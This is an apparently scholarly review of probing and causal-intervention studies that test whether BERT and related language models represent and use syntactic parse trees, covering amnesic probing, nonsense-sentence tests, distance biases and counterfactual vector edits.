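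The last layer is also the wrong place to test whether BERT uses tree distance. The output layer predicts each word from that word's vector alone, so the distance between two words' vectors can't affect its predictions. If BERT uses these distances, it must use them in earlier layers, where self-attention combines information from different words.

### Removing only a few directions

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tried to remove less unrelated information by deleting only the smallest subspace that holds a property. To find it, they projected the vectors onto fewer and fewer dimensions, trained a probe with a hidden layer each time, and took the lowest number of dimensions at which the probe stayed within 5 points of its best accuracy. In BERT-base, 5 or 6 dimensions were enough to label the link between two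 words, and 13 to 20 to identify a word's head.

They then removed two subspaces from BERT's last layer. One had three dimensions and distinguished verb forms, such as "bark" and "barks". The other had four and distinguished kinds of noun, such as singular and plural. They tested BERT on sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", in which a noun of a different number comes between the subject and its verb, and masked either the subject or the verb.

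When Hernandez and Andreas removed BERT's verb subspace, its preference for the correct verb form weakened, but its choice of subject hardly changed. Removing the noun subspace instead affected its choice of subject and hardly changed its preference for the correct verb form. Even without the verb subspace, BERT still predicted verbs where they belonged. The total probability it gave to verbs in the verb position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50, but it fell to 0.38 when they used INLP instead.

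This is good evidence that BERT's output layer relies on these few directions, because general damage would have affected subjects and verbs alike. However, the test used only 39 sentences, each in four variants, and it concerned the forms of words rather than the parse tree. By the last layer, BERT has presumably already identified which noun the verb agrees with, so removing the verb subspace there doesn't show how it did so. Hernandez and Andreas also probed for heads and dependency labels, but they did not remove those subspaces.

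### A retest of dependency labels

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of Elazar and colleagues' study with two methods that remove far fewer directions. The repeated experiments include those on dependency labels.

For each label, mean projection computes the average vector of the words that have it and the average vector of all other words. The difference between the two averages is the direction to remove. For example, if subjects averaged (3, 1) and all other words averaged (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and removing that direction would make both averages (0, 1). The method needs one direction per label, so 41 for dependency labels, and removes them all in a single step.

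LEACE also uses the labels to find a small subspace. It takes more computation but provably removes all linear information about the property.

The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each method removed dependency labels, with random controls that removed the same number of directions.

| Method | Visible, labels removed | Visible, random directions removed | Masked, labels removed | Masked, random directions removed |
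|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, repeated | 8.74 | 4.67 | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 | 44.61 | 56.70 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 | 48.20 | 56.54 |

In the repeated INLP experiments, removing random directions did more damage than removing the dependency labels, so those experiments couldn't show that BERT uses the labels. The newer methods passed the same random-direction control. With masked words, mean projection lowered accuracy by 12.4 points and LEACE by 8.8, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy above its original level. BERT's predictions of missing words therefore seem to depend on dependency labels, or on something closely tied to them.

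Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured how many independent dimensions the vectors lost, which helps to explain why INLP failed. In the masked experiment, INLP's 738 directions overlapped so much that removing them took away only 425 dimensions. Random directions hardly ever overlap like this, so removing 738 of them takes away nearly the whole space. The random control therefore removed much more than INLP, which it was meant to match. Mean projection removed only 33 dimensions.

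The reported figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say their repeat runs gave similar results. A bigger problem is that a word's dependency label reveals much of its part of speech, since subjects, for instance, are usually nouns or pronouns. Removing the labels therefore removes information about part of speech, and restoring them puts it back, so neither control can separate the two. Removing only the 12-tag part of speech by mean projection lowered the score by 8.4 points with masked words, so some of the 12.4-point drop for dependency labels may also come from losing part-of-speech information.

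### Removing the tree's own subspace

A more direct test would be to remove the roughly 64 directions that the structural probe uses from one of BERT's middle layers and measure how much worse the predictions get. Searches for preprints found no study that has done this with BERT, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The standard removal methods don't suit this test well, because they require a label for each word and tree distance is a property of pairs of words. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether models that translate sentences or turn them into logical formulas depend on syntax, but it too removes dependency labels and phrase boundaries rather than tree distance.

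Two studies from 2026 removed the subspaces of distance probes from other models, with different results. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers, small networks of the same type as BERT, on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". The nesting defines a tree, and they trained a distance probe on this tree. Removing eight of the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 48.5 points for eight random directions. In harder versions of the task, stopping each closing bracket from attending to its opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 points.

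Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models encode distance but can predict brackets without these directions. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the probe's predicted distances correlated only 0.35 with the true ones. They also trained the probe on vectors from the last layer, which no attention layer takes as input. When they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that the attention mechanism compares, attention to the correct opening bracket fell sharply. The models may therefore use information related to distance before the last layer, and BERT would also have to use it there.

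In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen language model. The model had to find the path between two nodes of a tree described in its prompt. Removing six dimensions that encoded distance and depth lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six along which the vectors varied most during the model's reasoning.

However, Dawes and colleagues reduced the vectors to the ten directions of greatest variation before training their probes, so the probes could only find directions that were likely to matter for other reasons too. The task also requires working out the tree, whereas BERT can often guess a missing word without parsing the sentence.

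An experiment that altered BERT's vectors to remove the trees would need a new probe trained on the altered vectors, as Jiang recommends. If a new distance probe still recovered the trees, the experiment would not have tested whether BERT needs them, whatever the effect on its predictions.

### Removing a property compared with changing it

INLP, mean projection and LEACE target only information that a linear classifier can read. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from single layers of BERT and then trained probes on the layers above. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so those layers had evidently recovered most of the information. One of Jiang's models still solved its task well after the removal had left a linear probe close to chance. A model may therefore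 use a property even if removing it with these methods lowers accuracy only slightly.

A large drop in performance can show that the model needs something in the removed directions, but not how the model uses it. Suppose BERT is given "The dog near the cats" followed by a masked verb, and removing all information about the parse tree from its vectors makes "bark" and "barks" equally probable. The drop would be the same whether BERT had been choosing the noun closest to the verb in the tree or using tree depth to find the subject.

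Counterfactual vectors allow a more specific test because they change the tree instead of removing it. General damage to the vectors would be unlikely to shift BERT's prediction consistently towards the verb form that the new tree requires.

This method can also fail if the vectors contain more than one copy of the tree. As *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) explains, the probe might use one copy while BERT's later layers use another. Researchers who changed only the probe's copy would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use syntax. INLP is less prone to this mistake because it removes copies until no linear classifier can find another.

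## Whether the probe reads syntax, word meaning or word order

Researchers can test whether BERT uses syntax by changing the tree that a probe finds in its vectors, but only if the probe responds to syntax. High scores on ordinary text don't show that it does, because syntactically linked words also tend to be close together and related in meaning. In "The dog near the cats barks", a probe could link "dog" to "barks" just because dogs bark and cats don't. "The dog near the cats purrs" is a better test because "dog" is still the subject, but "cats" is closer to "purrs" and more related to it in meaning.

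Linguists have long used nonsense to separate syntax from meaning. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, but it is grammatical and has a parse tree. A probe that responded only to syntax would parse such sentences as accurately as meaningful ones.

### Sentences made of pseudowords

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. They trained probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, a Universal Dependencies collection of web text. They then tested the probes on 1,398 other sentences, both in their original form and with pseudowords in place of many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They call the altered versions Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

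A pseudoword could replace only a word of the same detailed grammatical class, such as plural noun. For example, "They enjoyed the presentations" would become "They povicated the briticists", which has the same parse tree.

Maudslay and Cotterell probed the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used the structural probe and the parser from Hall Maudslay and colleagues' earlier study, which they call the perceptron probe. They compared the results with several baselines:

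- The models' initial vectors contain only a word's identity and position.
- Another set of vectors joins fastText's context-free word vectors to BERT's position vectors.
- The left-to-right chain is the one that Hewitt and Manning used.
- The majority tree is the most typical tree for each sentence length. To build it, Maudslay and Cotterell counted how often each pair of positions was linked in training sentences of that length, and took the tree with the highest total count. Sentences of more than 40 words were too rare for this, so they got the chain.

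All three models did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences, with UUAS falling by an average of 15.4 points under the perceptron probe. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak reads BERT's scores from their chart as 78.9 on ordinary sentences and 67.1 on Jabberwocky, a drop of 11.8 points. BERT still beat the fastText baseline by 20.4 points.

With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree in distance Spearman fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the chain's 0.584.

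BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041 between the two sets of sentences. Maudslay and Cotterell emphasise that this was 53% of its lead over the majority tree, a baseline that ignores the words and so scores the same on both sets. The baseline was already close to BERT because, in English, the positions of two words are a good guide to how far apart they are in the tree, so even a small fall is a large percentage of the lead.

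### Two explanations for the drop

Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning. A probe trained on ordinary sentences could learn to place "enjoyed" and "presentations" close together because presentations are something people plausibly enjoy. The nonsense words "povicated" and "briticists" have no meanings that a probe could use in this way.

Alternatively, BERT may handle unfamiliar words badly. It splits a pseudoword into several tokens, and Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first token's vector for any split word, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors. The first token of "povicated" is unlikely to include the ending "-ed", which helps to mark the word as a verb. Self-attention could pass that information to the first token, but some of the drop may still come from using only that token's vector.

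Replacing words with pseudowords also removes grammatical information. "Enjoy" takes an object, for example, but a reader can't tell whether "povicate" does. If the probe does worse because it lacks this information, that isn't evidence that it relies on meaning.

Maudslay and Cotterell don't use their results to claim either that BERT is still a syntactic prodigy or that it can no longer be said to encode syntax. They accept that the fault may lie with the probes. They didn't have enough pseudowords to train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences too, which would have been a fairer test. They criticize the field because, in their view, it had not yet rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax.

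They add that even a near-perfect score on Jabberwocky sentences would not show a deep understanding of syntax, because the probes predict only undirected trees without labels. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others, which makes the right one easier to guess. If the trees also had directions and labels from the 36 relations of Universal Dependencies, there would be over a billion possibilities.

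### Nonsense made of real words

Nonsense sentences made of real words avoid the problem of unfamiliar input. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues replaced content words in Universal Dependencies treebanks with other words from the same treebank. Each replacement had to have appeared elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. A verb with an object, for example, could be replaced only by another verb that takes an object.

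Their probe combines a linear distance map like Hewitt and Manning's with a linear classifier that labels each word's relation to its head. It produces directed trees, so they report the percentage of words assigned the correct head. With multilingual BERT, this score was 3.2 to 4.4 points lower on nonsense text in English, French, German and Russian, and 7.3 points lower in Arabic. The English score fell from 74.2 to 70.4. RoBERTa-base's score fell from 70.9 to 67.3.

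Even these drops may overstate the role of meaning, because some of the nonsense sentences were probably ungrammatical. Human judges accepted about 78% of a sample of 39 English sentences as grammatical. The probe did worse when Arps and colleagues matched replacements only by part of speech, and not by which relations a word can take part in. This suggests that the probe uses information about what kinds of dependents a word takes, which pseudowords can't provide.

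Chervenak found a much larger drop with Hewitt and Manning's own probe and sentences from the Penn Treebank. Each replacement word had to match the original in part of speech and in a more detailed grammatical category. For each sentence, Chervenak generated ten candidates and kept the one whose words were least likely to occur together in the corpus. For example, "The company is being acquired" could become "The freezer is being adjourned". On 500 sentences, UUAS fell from 76.4 to 52.4. On 68 sentences that two human raters had also checked for matching structure, it fell from 78.2 to 56.6.

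| Replacement words | Model | Score | Original sentences | Altered sentences | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords | BERT-large | UUAS | 78.9 | 67.1 | 85% |
| Real words | Multilingual BERT (English) | Correct heads | 74.2 | 70.4 | 95% |
| Real words | RoBERTa-base | Correct heads | 70.9 | 67.3 | 95% |
| Real words that rarely occur together, 500 sentences | BERT | UUAS | 76.4 | 52.4 | 69% |
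| Real words that rarely occur together, 68 sentences | BERT | UUAS | 78.2 | 56.6 | 72% |

The difference between 95% and 69% is hard to explain with confidence. Chervenak chose the least related words, whereas Arps and colleagues chose at random among words that fit. The studies also used different probes, treebanks and scores.

Meaning probably explains only part of Chervenak's result. The probe's accuracy fell more on links between two content words than on links between a content word and a function word, as expected if the probe relied on meaning. But it also fell on links between determiners and nouns, which Chervenak had not expected because the noun's meaning should hardly matter there. The substitutions may have disturbed BERT's processing in other ways. Arps and colleagues' result also has broader support, because it covers five languages and barely changed when they repeated it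 with other random choices. Chervenak's paper doesn't appear to have been peer-reviewed.

### The bias towards nearby words

Researchers can't remove a sentence's word order the way they can replace its words. Diego-Simón and colleagues instead used controlled sentences that varied the distance between the subject and verb, and the nouns between them. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using the English Web Treebank. Only BERT-large belongs to the BERT family.

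They tested whether the predicted tree contained the link between a subject and its verb in three constructions, each with one to three levels of nesting:

| Construction | Example with two levels | Position of subjects and verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Each phrase moves the subject further from the verb |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | The innermost pair is adjacent and the outer pairs are further apart |
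| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Every pair is equally close |

A program filled these patterns with randomly chosen words, so word meaning is little help to the probe in finding the subject, since mice, cats and foxes can all move.

The clearest evidence of a bias towards nearby words is the 0.4 drop in accuracy when adverbs separate the subject from its verb, because no other noun in those sentences could be the subject. One likely reason is that most links in the probe's training data joined adjacent words, so the bias could come from the treebank rather than the model's vectors.

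Depth also affects the probe's accuracy when distance stays the same. In right-branching sentences, accuracy fell for more deeply nested clauses, though it rose somewhat for the last one. In centre-embedded sentences, the probe recovered the innermost pair less often when more clauses surrounded it, although the pair's two words were always adjacent. Within a single centre-embedded sentence, however, accuracy was higher for the inner pairs than for the outer ones. The words in inner pairs are deeper but closer together, so distance seems to have the stronger effect.

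When the probe fails on "The mouse by the cat moves", it tends to link "moves" to both the right subject, "mouse", and a wrong one, "cat". A tree can't contain a loop, so the probe can't also link "mouse" to "cat".

Diego-Simón and colleagues describe this failure as "somewhat mitigated" in BERT-large and point out that BERT's attention works in both directions. Llama and Mistral compute the vector for "mouse" using only the words up to that point. The verb "moves" comes later, so the vector can't reflect which verb the noun belongs to.

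Other mistakes show that the probe responds to more than proximity. The polar probe did worse when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when it had a different number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", although "cat" and "cats" are equally close to the verb. It also made more mistakes when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The mouse by the cat move". In both comparisons, the probe did better when agreement pointed to the correct subject, which suggests that the vectors it reads reflect agreement.

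Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of the words had little effect on the probe's accuracy. They measured predictability by surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability in its context. Surprisal had almost no effect in ordinary text. In the controlled sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was more surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. These results fit Arps and colleagues' small drops better than Chervenak's large one, although ordinary text contains few word combinations as odd as "adjourned freezer".

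Despite these errors, the probes were far more accurate than a baseline that predicted tree distance from the number of words between two positions, plus a little random noise. So a preference for nearby words explains many of the probes' mistakes but not their overall success.

### How distance affects different relations

Vigneaux and colleagues confirmed the effect of distance on BERT-base and the four other models in their rerun. On average, accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of separation and then levels off. But some relations span much longer distances than others. In 90% of cases, an article or other determiner is at most 3 words from its noun, while for adverbial clauses the limit is 17 words.

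In their statistical model of 42 relations, doubling the typical distance between a relation's two words lowers its recovery by about 17 percentage points, with the other factors held fixed. But clauses that serve as the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", vary the most in distance, and the probe recovers them about equally well at short and long distances, so it can't be relying on proximity, at least for these clauses.

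The same model also estimates the effect of varied heads. Its measure of diversity counts similar words as partly the same, so four equally common heads would have a diversity of 2 bits if their vectors were unrelated, but close to 0 if they were near-synonyms. Each additional bit lowered recovery by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. If a model represented "subject of" in the same way for every verb, the variety of verbs shouldn't affect how well the relation is recovered. They also suspect that the models learn some of the best-recovered relations as familiar word sequences, because these relations include fixed expressions. However, the evidence on diversity is a correlation across relations, and relations with varied heads may be harder to recover for other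 reasons.

### Holding proximity and tree distance fixed

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares three kinds of question: "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In each, "him" or "he" is one link from the last verb in the tree. Compared with the first question, the probe placed these two words farther apart in the second and closer together in the third. This held in most layers of each of the 13 models tested.

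Comparing the first and third questions is the stronger test, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both. Neither word order nor tree distance can explain why the probe puts "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". The pronoun's form might explain it, since "he" is normally a subject and "him" an object. That would still be a grammatical cue, though a more ordinary one than the Chomskyan phases the study proposes.

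To rule out cues in the words themselves, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the internal vector of the main verb, such as "think", with one from another version of the question. In 8 of the 13 models, this changed the pronoun–verb distance and the distance from "what" to the pronoun in opposite directions, as their theory predicts. The pronoun's form can't explain that result, because it stayed the same.

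None of the 13 models belongs to the BERT family. Kennedy's earlier studies, which used a similar design, did include BERT and RoBERTa.

### How much of the score remains

Hewitt and Manning's scores give a minimum for how much of the probe's accuracy proximity can't explain. The left-to-right chain, which links each word to the next, has a UUAS of 48.9, so 48.9% of the correct links join neighbours. Even if the probe on BERT-large recovered all of these, it needed 66% of the links between words that aren't neighbours (33.6 of the other 51.1 points) to reach its score of 82.5. The random recurrent layer could have reached its score of 59.8 with only 21% of them.

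A similar calculation for nonsense sentences removes most of the help from meaning as well. If about half the links in the English Web Treebank also join neighbours, the probe must find at least 34% of the more distant links to score 67.1 on pseudowords with BERT-large, and at least 41% to score 70.4 on real-word nonsense with multilingual BERT. The true shares are higher if the probes missed any links between neighbours, as they almost certainly did. Chervenak's 52.4 implies a minimum of only 7%, assuming those sentences have as many neighbouring links as Hewitt and Manning's. The probes can therefore recover a large part of the tree without help from meaning or adjacency if Arps and colleagues' small drops are typical, but possibly very little if Chervenak's are.

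## Whether changing the tree changes the word BERT predicts

In some sentences, one missing word determines which of two parse trees is correct. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ tall", filling the blank with "were" means the boy and the dog are both tall, while "was" means only the dog is. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences like this to test whether BERT relies on tree distance. They altered BERT's contextual vectors until a probe found one tree or the other in them, then checked whether BERT's choice of word changed to match.

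### Two trees for one sentence

With "were", the sentence means that the woman saw that the boy and the dog were tall. With "was", it joins two clauses, "the woman saw the boy" and "the dog was tall". Tucker and colleagues don't name the annotation scheme for their trees. The distances below follow Universal Dependencies, where "was" and "were" depend on the adjective and, when "and" joins two nouns, the second noun depends on the first.

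| Pair | Distance if "were" fits | Distance if "was" fits |
|---|---|---|
| gap–tall | 1 | 1 |
| gap–boy | 2 | 3 |
| gap–dog | 3 | 2 |
| boy–dog | 1 | 3 |

In the "were" tree, "boy" is the subject of "tall", so the path from the gap to "boy" runs through "tall", and "dog", which depends on "boy", is one link further away. In the "was" tree, "dog" is the subject of "tall" and "boy" is the object of "saw". The path from the gap to "boy" then runs through both "tall" and "saw", so "boy" is one link further away than "dog". In a scheme where the adjective depends on the verb, both nouns would be one link closer to the gap, but their distances would still swap.

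Copying the number of the closest noun in the tree worked for "The dog near the cats barks", but here it would give a singular verb because "boy" and "dog" are both singular. To choose "were", BERT also has to detect that the subject includes a second noun, which it could do from the distance between "boy" and "dog".

### Altering the vectors

Tucker and colleagues run a sentence through BERT up to a chosen layer to get a vector for each word. They then pick one of the two trees and compute the probe's loss for it. Researchers normally train a probe by using gradient descent to change its weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Here, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to change the vectors instead. They run the resulting counterfactual vectors through BERT's remaining layers and compare its predictions with the original ones.

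For the linear distance probe, the predicted distance between two words rises fastest when **h**ᵢ moves in the direction

2BᵀB(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)

and **h**ⱼ moves in the opposite direction. Each step therefore pushes two words apart if the probe places them too close together for the chosen tree, and pulls them together if it places them too far apart.

Suppose each vector is a single number, B leaves it unchanged, and the gap is at 0 and "boy" at 1.4. The predicted distance is 1.4², or 1.96, which is about right for the "were" tree, but the "was" tree requires 3. The gradient of the predicted distance is 2.8 for "boy" and −2.8 for the gap, so with a step size of 0.01, "boy" moves to 1.428 and the gap to −0.028. The predicted distance rises to 2.12 after this step and to 2.90 after five steps.

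In the real experiment, each step has to improve the distances between all pairs of words at once. Tucker and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each number in a vector. This scaling can spread the changes beyond the directions the probe uses, so even an edit made with the linear probe may alter other information. They stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 steps, though limits as low as 50 gave similar results.

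### The experiment

Tucker and colleagues studied a version of BERT-large trained with whole-word masking, which hides all the tokens of a chosen word together. They used Hewitt and Manning's linear distance and depth probes and added two non-linear distance probes, with two and three layers. They trained each kind of probe on 5,000 Penn Treebank sentences, once for BERT's initial vectors and once for each of its 24 layers. All the probes recovered trees well, and the non-linear distance probes were more accurate than the linear one.

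The test sentences came in two sets. The first contained 243 coordination sentences like the one above. A program built them from a template with five slots and three choices for each, such as "man", "woman" or "child" for the first noun.

The second set had 60 garden-path sentences, which readers tend to parse one way at first and then have to revise. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", an adverb such as "immediately" in the gap makes the vet the one who ran, while a noun or pronoun such as "she" makes the vet the one the dog scratched. "Vet" is two links from the gap in the first parse tree and three in the second. Tucker and colleagues took 24 of the sentences from an earlier study of human reading and generated the other 36 from a template.

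For the coordination sentences, they compared the probabilities of five words, "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as", after rescaling them to sum to 1. For the garden-path sentences, they used 18 words that BERT often predicted with the original or altered vectors. They used one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences between paired results by size and check whether the differences in the predicted direction outweigh the others. They counted an effect as significant if *p* was below 0.01.

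### Results by layer

The three-layer distance probe gave the clearest results:

| Sentences | Significant effect | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The plural parse raised plural verbs more than the singular parse did | 4 to 21 |
| Coordination | The plural parse made plural verbs more probable than they were originally | 6 to 14, among others |
| Garden-path | The adverb parse raised adverbs more than the noun parse did | 5 to 19 |
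| Garden-path | The adverb parse made adverbs more probable than they were originally | 4 to 13 |

BERT originally predicted "it" and "they" for the missing word in one garden-path sentence. When Tucker and colleagues edited the fifth layer to fit the parse in which the missing word is an adverb, adverbs such as "suddenly" became more probable. Editing the layer to fit the other parse made nouns and pronouns more probable.

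The effect of the parse was not significant in the last few layers. This makes sense if BERT uses the distances between words, because an edit that late leaves few or no attention layers to act on the new distances.

The linear distance probe produced changes in the same direction as the non-linear ones, but was less effective. The depth probe produced no consistent changes, and depth probes with more layers did no better. Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT seems to use a representation based on tree distance when it fills in masked words. They did not find similar evidence for a version of BERT fine-tuned for question answering.

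The depth result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because editing depth does little to indicate whether the two nouns belong together. In the coordination example, "boy" and "dog" are each one link deeper in the "were" tree than in the "was" tree, but "dog" is one link deeper than "boy" in both. Tucker and colleagues revisited depth in 2022 with probes trained using dropout.

### Whether damage or a shortcut could explain the effect

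Both edits start from the same vectors, use the same probe and aim at a valid tree for the sentence, so comparing them controls for general damage better than comparing altered vectors with unaltered ones does.

Comparing the two edits is not a perfect control, because they may differ in size. Suppose BERT starts out strongly preferring "was" and its vectors already fit the "was" tree fairly well. The edit towards the "were" tree would then have to be larger and would do more damage. If damage made BERT less certain, "were" would become more probable, as the hypothesis predicts. But this damage would not also make "was" more probable after the opposite edit. Tucker and colleagues report that edits with the distance probes shifted predictions in both directions, so damage is an unlikely explanation. A random edit of the same size would still have been a useful check.

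The design doesn't exclude another possible explanation. The probes were trained on ordinary text, in which the verbs were visible, so a probe may have learned that a plural verb after two singular nouns suggests a joint subject. Gradient descent could then reduce the loss partly by making the gap's vector resemble that of a plural verb. BERT would predict "were" because the edit had supplied the verb's number, regardless of the distances between the words.

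This would be possible because BERT keeps number information at the verb's position. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) found that BERT's choice of verb form relies on a linear encoding of the subject's number. The encoding starts at the subject's position and reaches the verb's position by the final layer. Changing the encoding had predictable effects on how accurately BERT conjugated verbs.

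The results by layer are some evidence against the shortcut. An edit that wrote the verb's number directly into the gap's vector should work well in the last layers, where BERT is about to predict the word from that vector, but Tucker and colleagues found no significant difference between the parses there. A more direct test would edit the vectors of the other words but not the gap's.

The *p*-values also overstate the evidence. The Wilcoxon test treats each sentence as independent, but each of the three choices for a slot in the coordination template appears in 81 of the 243 sentences. If BERT responded unusually to "building", for example, that could affect a third of the data. The experiment is closer to a test of a few constructions and a small vocabulary than to 243 separate tests. The garden-path results reduce this concern because they involve a different construction, and the 24 sentences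 from the earlier study gave similar results to the 36 generated ones.

The effects in the coordination sentences appear only in plots of the average probability of plural verbs. They were significant across many layers, which shows that their direction was consistent, but not that BERT relies mainly on tree distance to choose the verb.

### Distance information and linear geometry

These results support two claims to different degrees: that BERT uses information about which words are close in the tree, and that it uses the linear geometry Hewitt and Manning found.

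Tucker and colleagues' best evidence comes from the non-linear probes, which can find tree distances even when BERT's vectors are not arranged as a tree. It therefore supports the claim that BERT uses information about the parse tree more than the claim that it uses a tree-like arrangement of vectors. The main evidence for that arrangement being used is the weaker effects found with the linear distance probe.

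The non-linear probes also recovered trees more accurately, so the gap between the probes doesn't show that BERT ignores the linear geometry. A less accurate probe would guide gradient descent less well even if BERT did use linear distances. Edits made with the linear probe might also change one copy of the tree while BERT's later layers use another.

Tucker and colleagues also question the usual preference for simple probes. If edits made with a more complex probe change BERT's predictions in the expected way, the probe must have detected something that affects those predictions, so its complexity matters less.

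### Whether the edits are adversarial attacks

Reviewers noted that this method resembles adversarial attacks, which use gradients to find tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Gradient descent might likewise find vectors that produce the desired probe output through some quirk, without representing a different tree.

Tucker and colleagues reply that their edits switch between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence, whereas an adversarial attack is meant to produce a wrong answer. They also look for vectors that change both the probe's output and BERT's. They consider an edit that changes only the probe's output informative too, because it shows that the probe and BERT rely on different features.

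The first part of the reply is not quite enough, since an edit designed to produce a valid tree can still do so through a quirk of the probe. A better defence is that the method computes its gradients from the probe alone, without taking into account how BERT's later layers will respond. If an edit exploited a quirk of the probe, there would be no particular reason to expect it to make the right verb more probable.

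The counterfactual vectors may still be unlike any that BERT produces from real text. Tucker and colleagues checked that the altered vectors gave the intended trees, but they used the same probe that the edits were designed to satisfy. A better check would be to fill the gap in their ambiguous sentences with "were" or "was" and test whether the edits moved the other words' vectors towards those BERT computes for the completed sentence.

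### Relative clauses and agreement

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) developed a more controlled kind of edit, AlterRep, and used it to test whether BERT relies on the boundaries of relative clauses (clauses that describe a noun).

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT treated the gap as part of the relative clause, it should be more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

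AlterRep starts with INLP, the algorithm behind amnesic probing, which here finds eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. AlterRep keeps everything perpendicular to these directions and sets the vector's position along them:

new **h** = **h**ₙ ± α Σ |**w** · **h**| **w**

The sum runs over the eight directions **w**, each of length 1, and **h**ₙ is the part of the vector perpendicular to all of them. The plus sign places the word inside a relative clause and the minus sign places it outside. The factor α sets the strength of the edit and was 4 in the main experiments. With that value, a component of −0.5 along one direction becomes 2 for "inside" and −2 for "outside". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that all the original classifiers will then classify the edited vector as intended.

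They found the directions using sentences whose verbs were all in the past tense. Apart from "was" and "were", English past-tense verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn anything about a verb's number. The shortcut that might affect Tucker and colleagues' results is therefore much less likely here.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the gap's vector, one layer at a time, and measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". In BERT-base, this share averaged 8% before any edit. Editing the vector to represent the gap as inside the relative clause raised the share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Editing it to represent the gap as outside the clause lowered the share by at most 2 points, but BERT was already right in 95% of sentences. In sentences where BERT had preferred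 the wrong verb, the same edit lowered the share by up to 16 points.

The effects appeared in layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base and 12 to 17 of BERT-large, although probes could detect relative clauses in every layer. The edits had no significant effect on sentences without relative clauses or on those where both nouns were singular or both were plural. Edits along ten sets of random directions sometimes changed the error probability slightly, but not in the predicted pattern. Edits along directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected predictions for other types, though less strongly.

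This result is good evidence that BERT uses some syntactic information in its middle layers. But whether a word is inside a relative clause is only one fact about the parse tree, and a model could encode it without representing tree distances. The result makes it more plausible that BERT uses the tree's geometry, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe gradient-based edits as more expressive than their own method, AlterRep, but "less controllable". They also caution that a negative result with AlterRep would be hard to interpret, because BERT's later layers are non-linear and may transform the altered vector in ways that a linear method can't capture.

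### How precisely the two methods work

Canby, Davies and colleagues (*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, 2024) compared AlterRep with gradient-based edits on BERT. They changed the subject's encoded grammatical number in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", then checked the altered vectors with separate probes. One score measured how completely an edit changed the subject's number, and another measured how well it preserved the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys". A perfect edit would score 1 on both.

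| Method, last layer | Subject's number changed | Other noun's number preserved |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP, which removes the information | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The gradient-based edits made most of the intended change, but they also disturbed unrelated information about the other noun. When Canby and colleagues balanced the scores for these two effects, gradient-based methods did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 of 12, and AlterRep did better in the last three.

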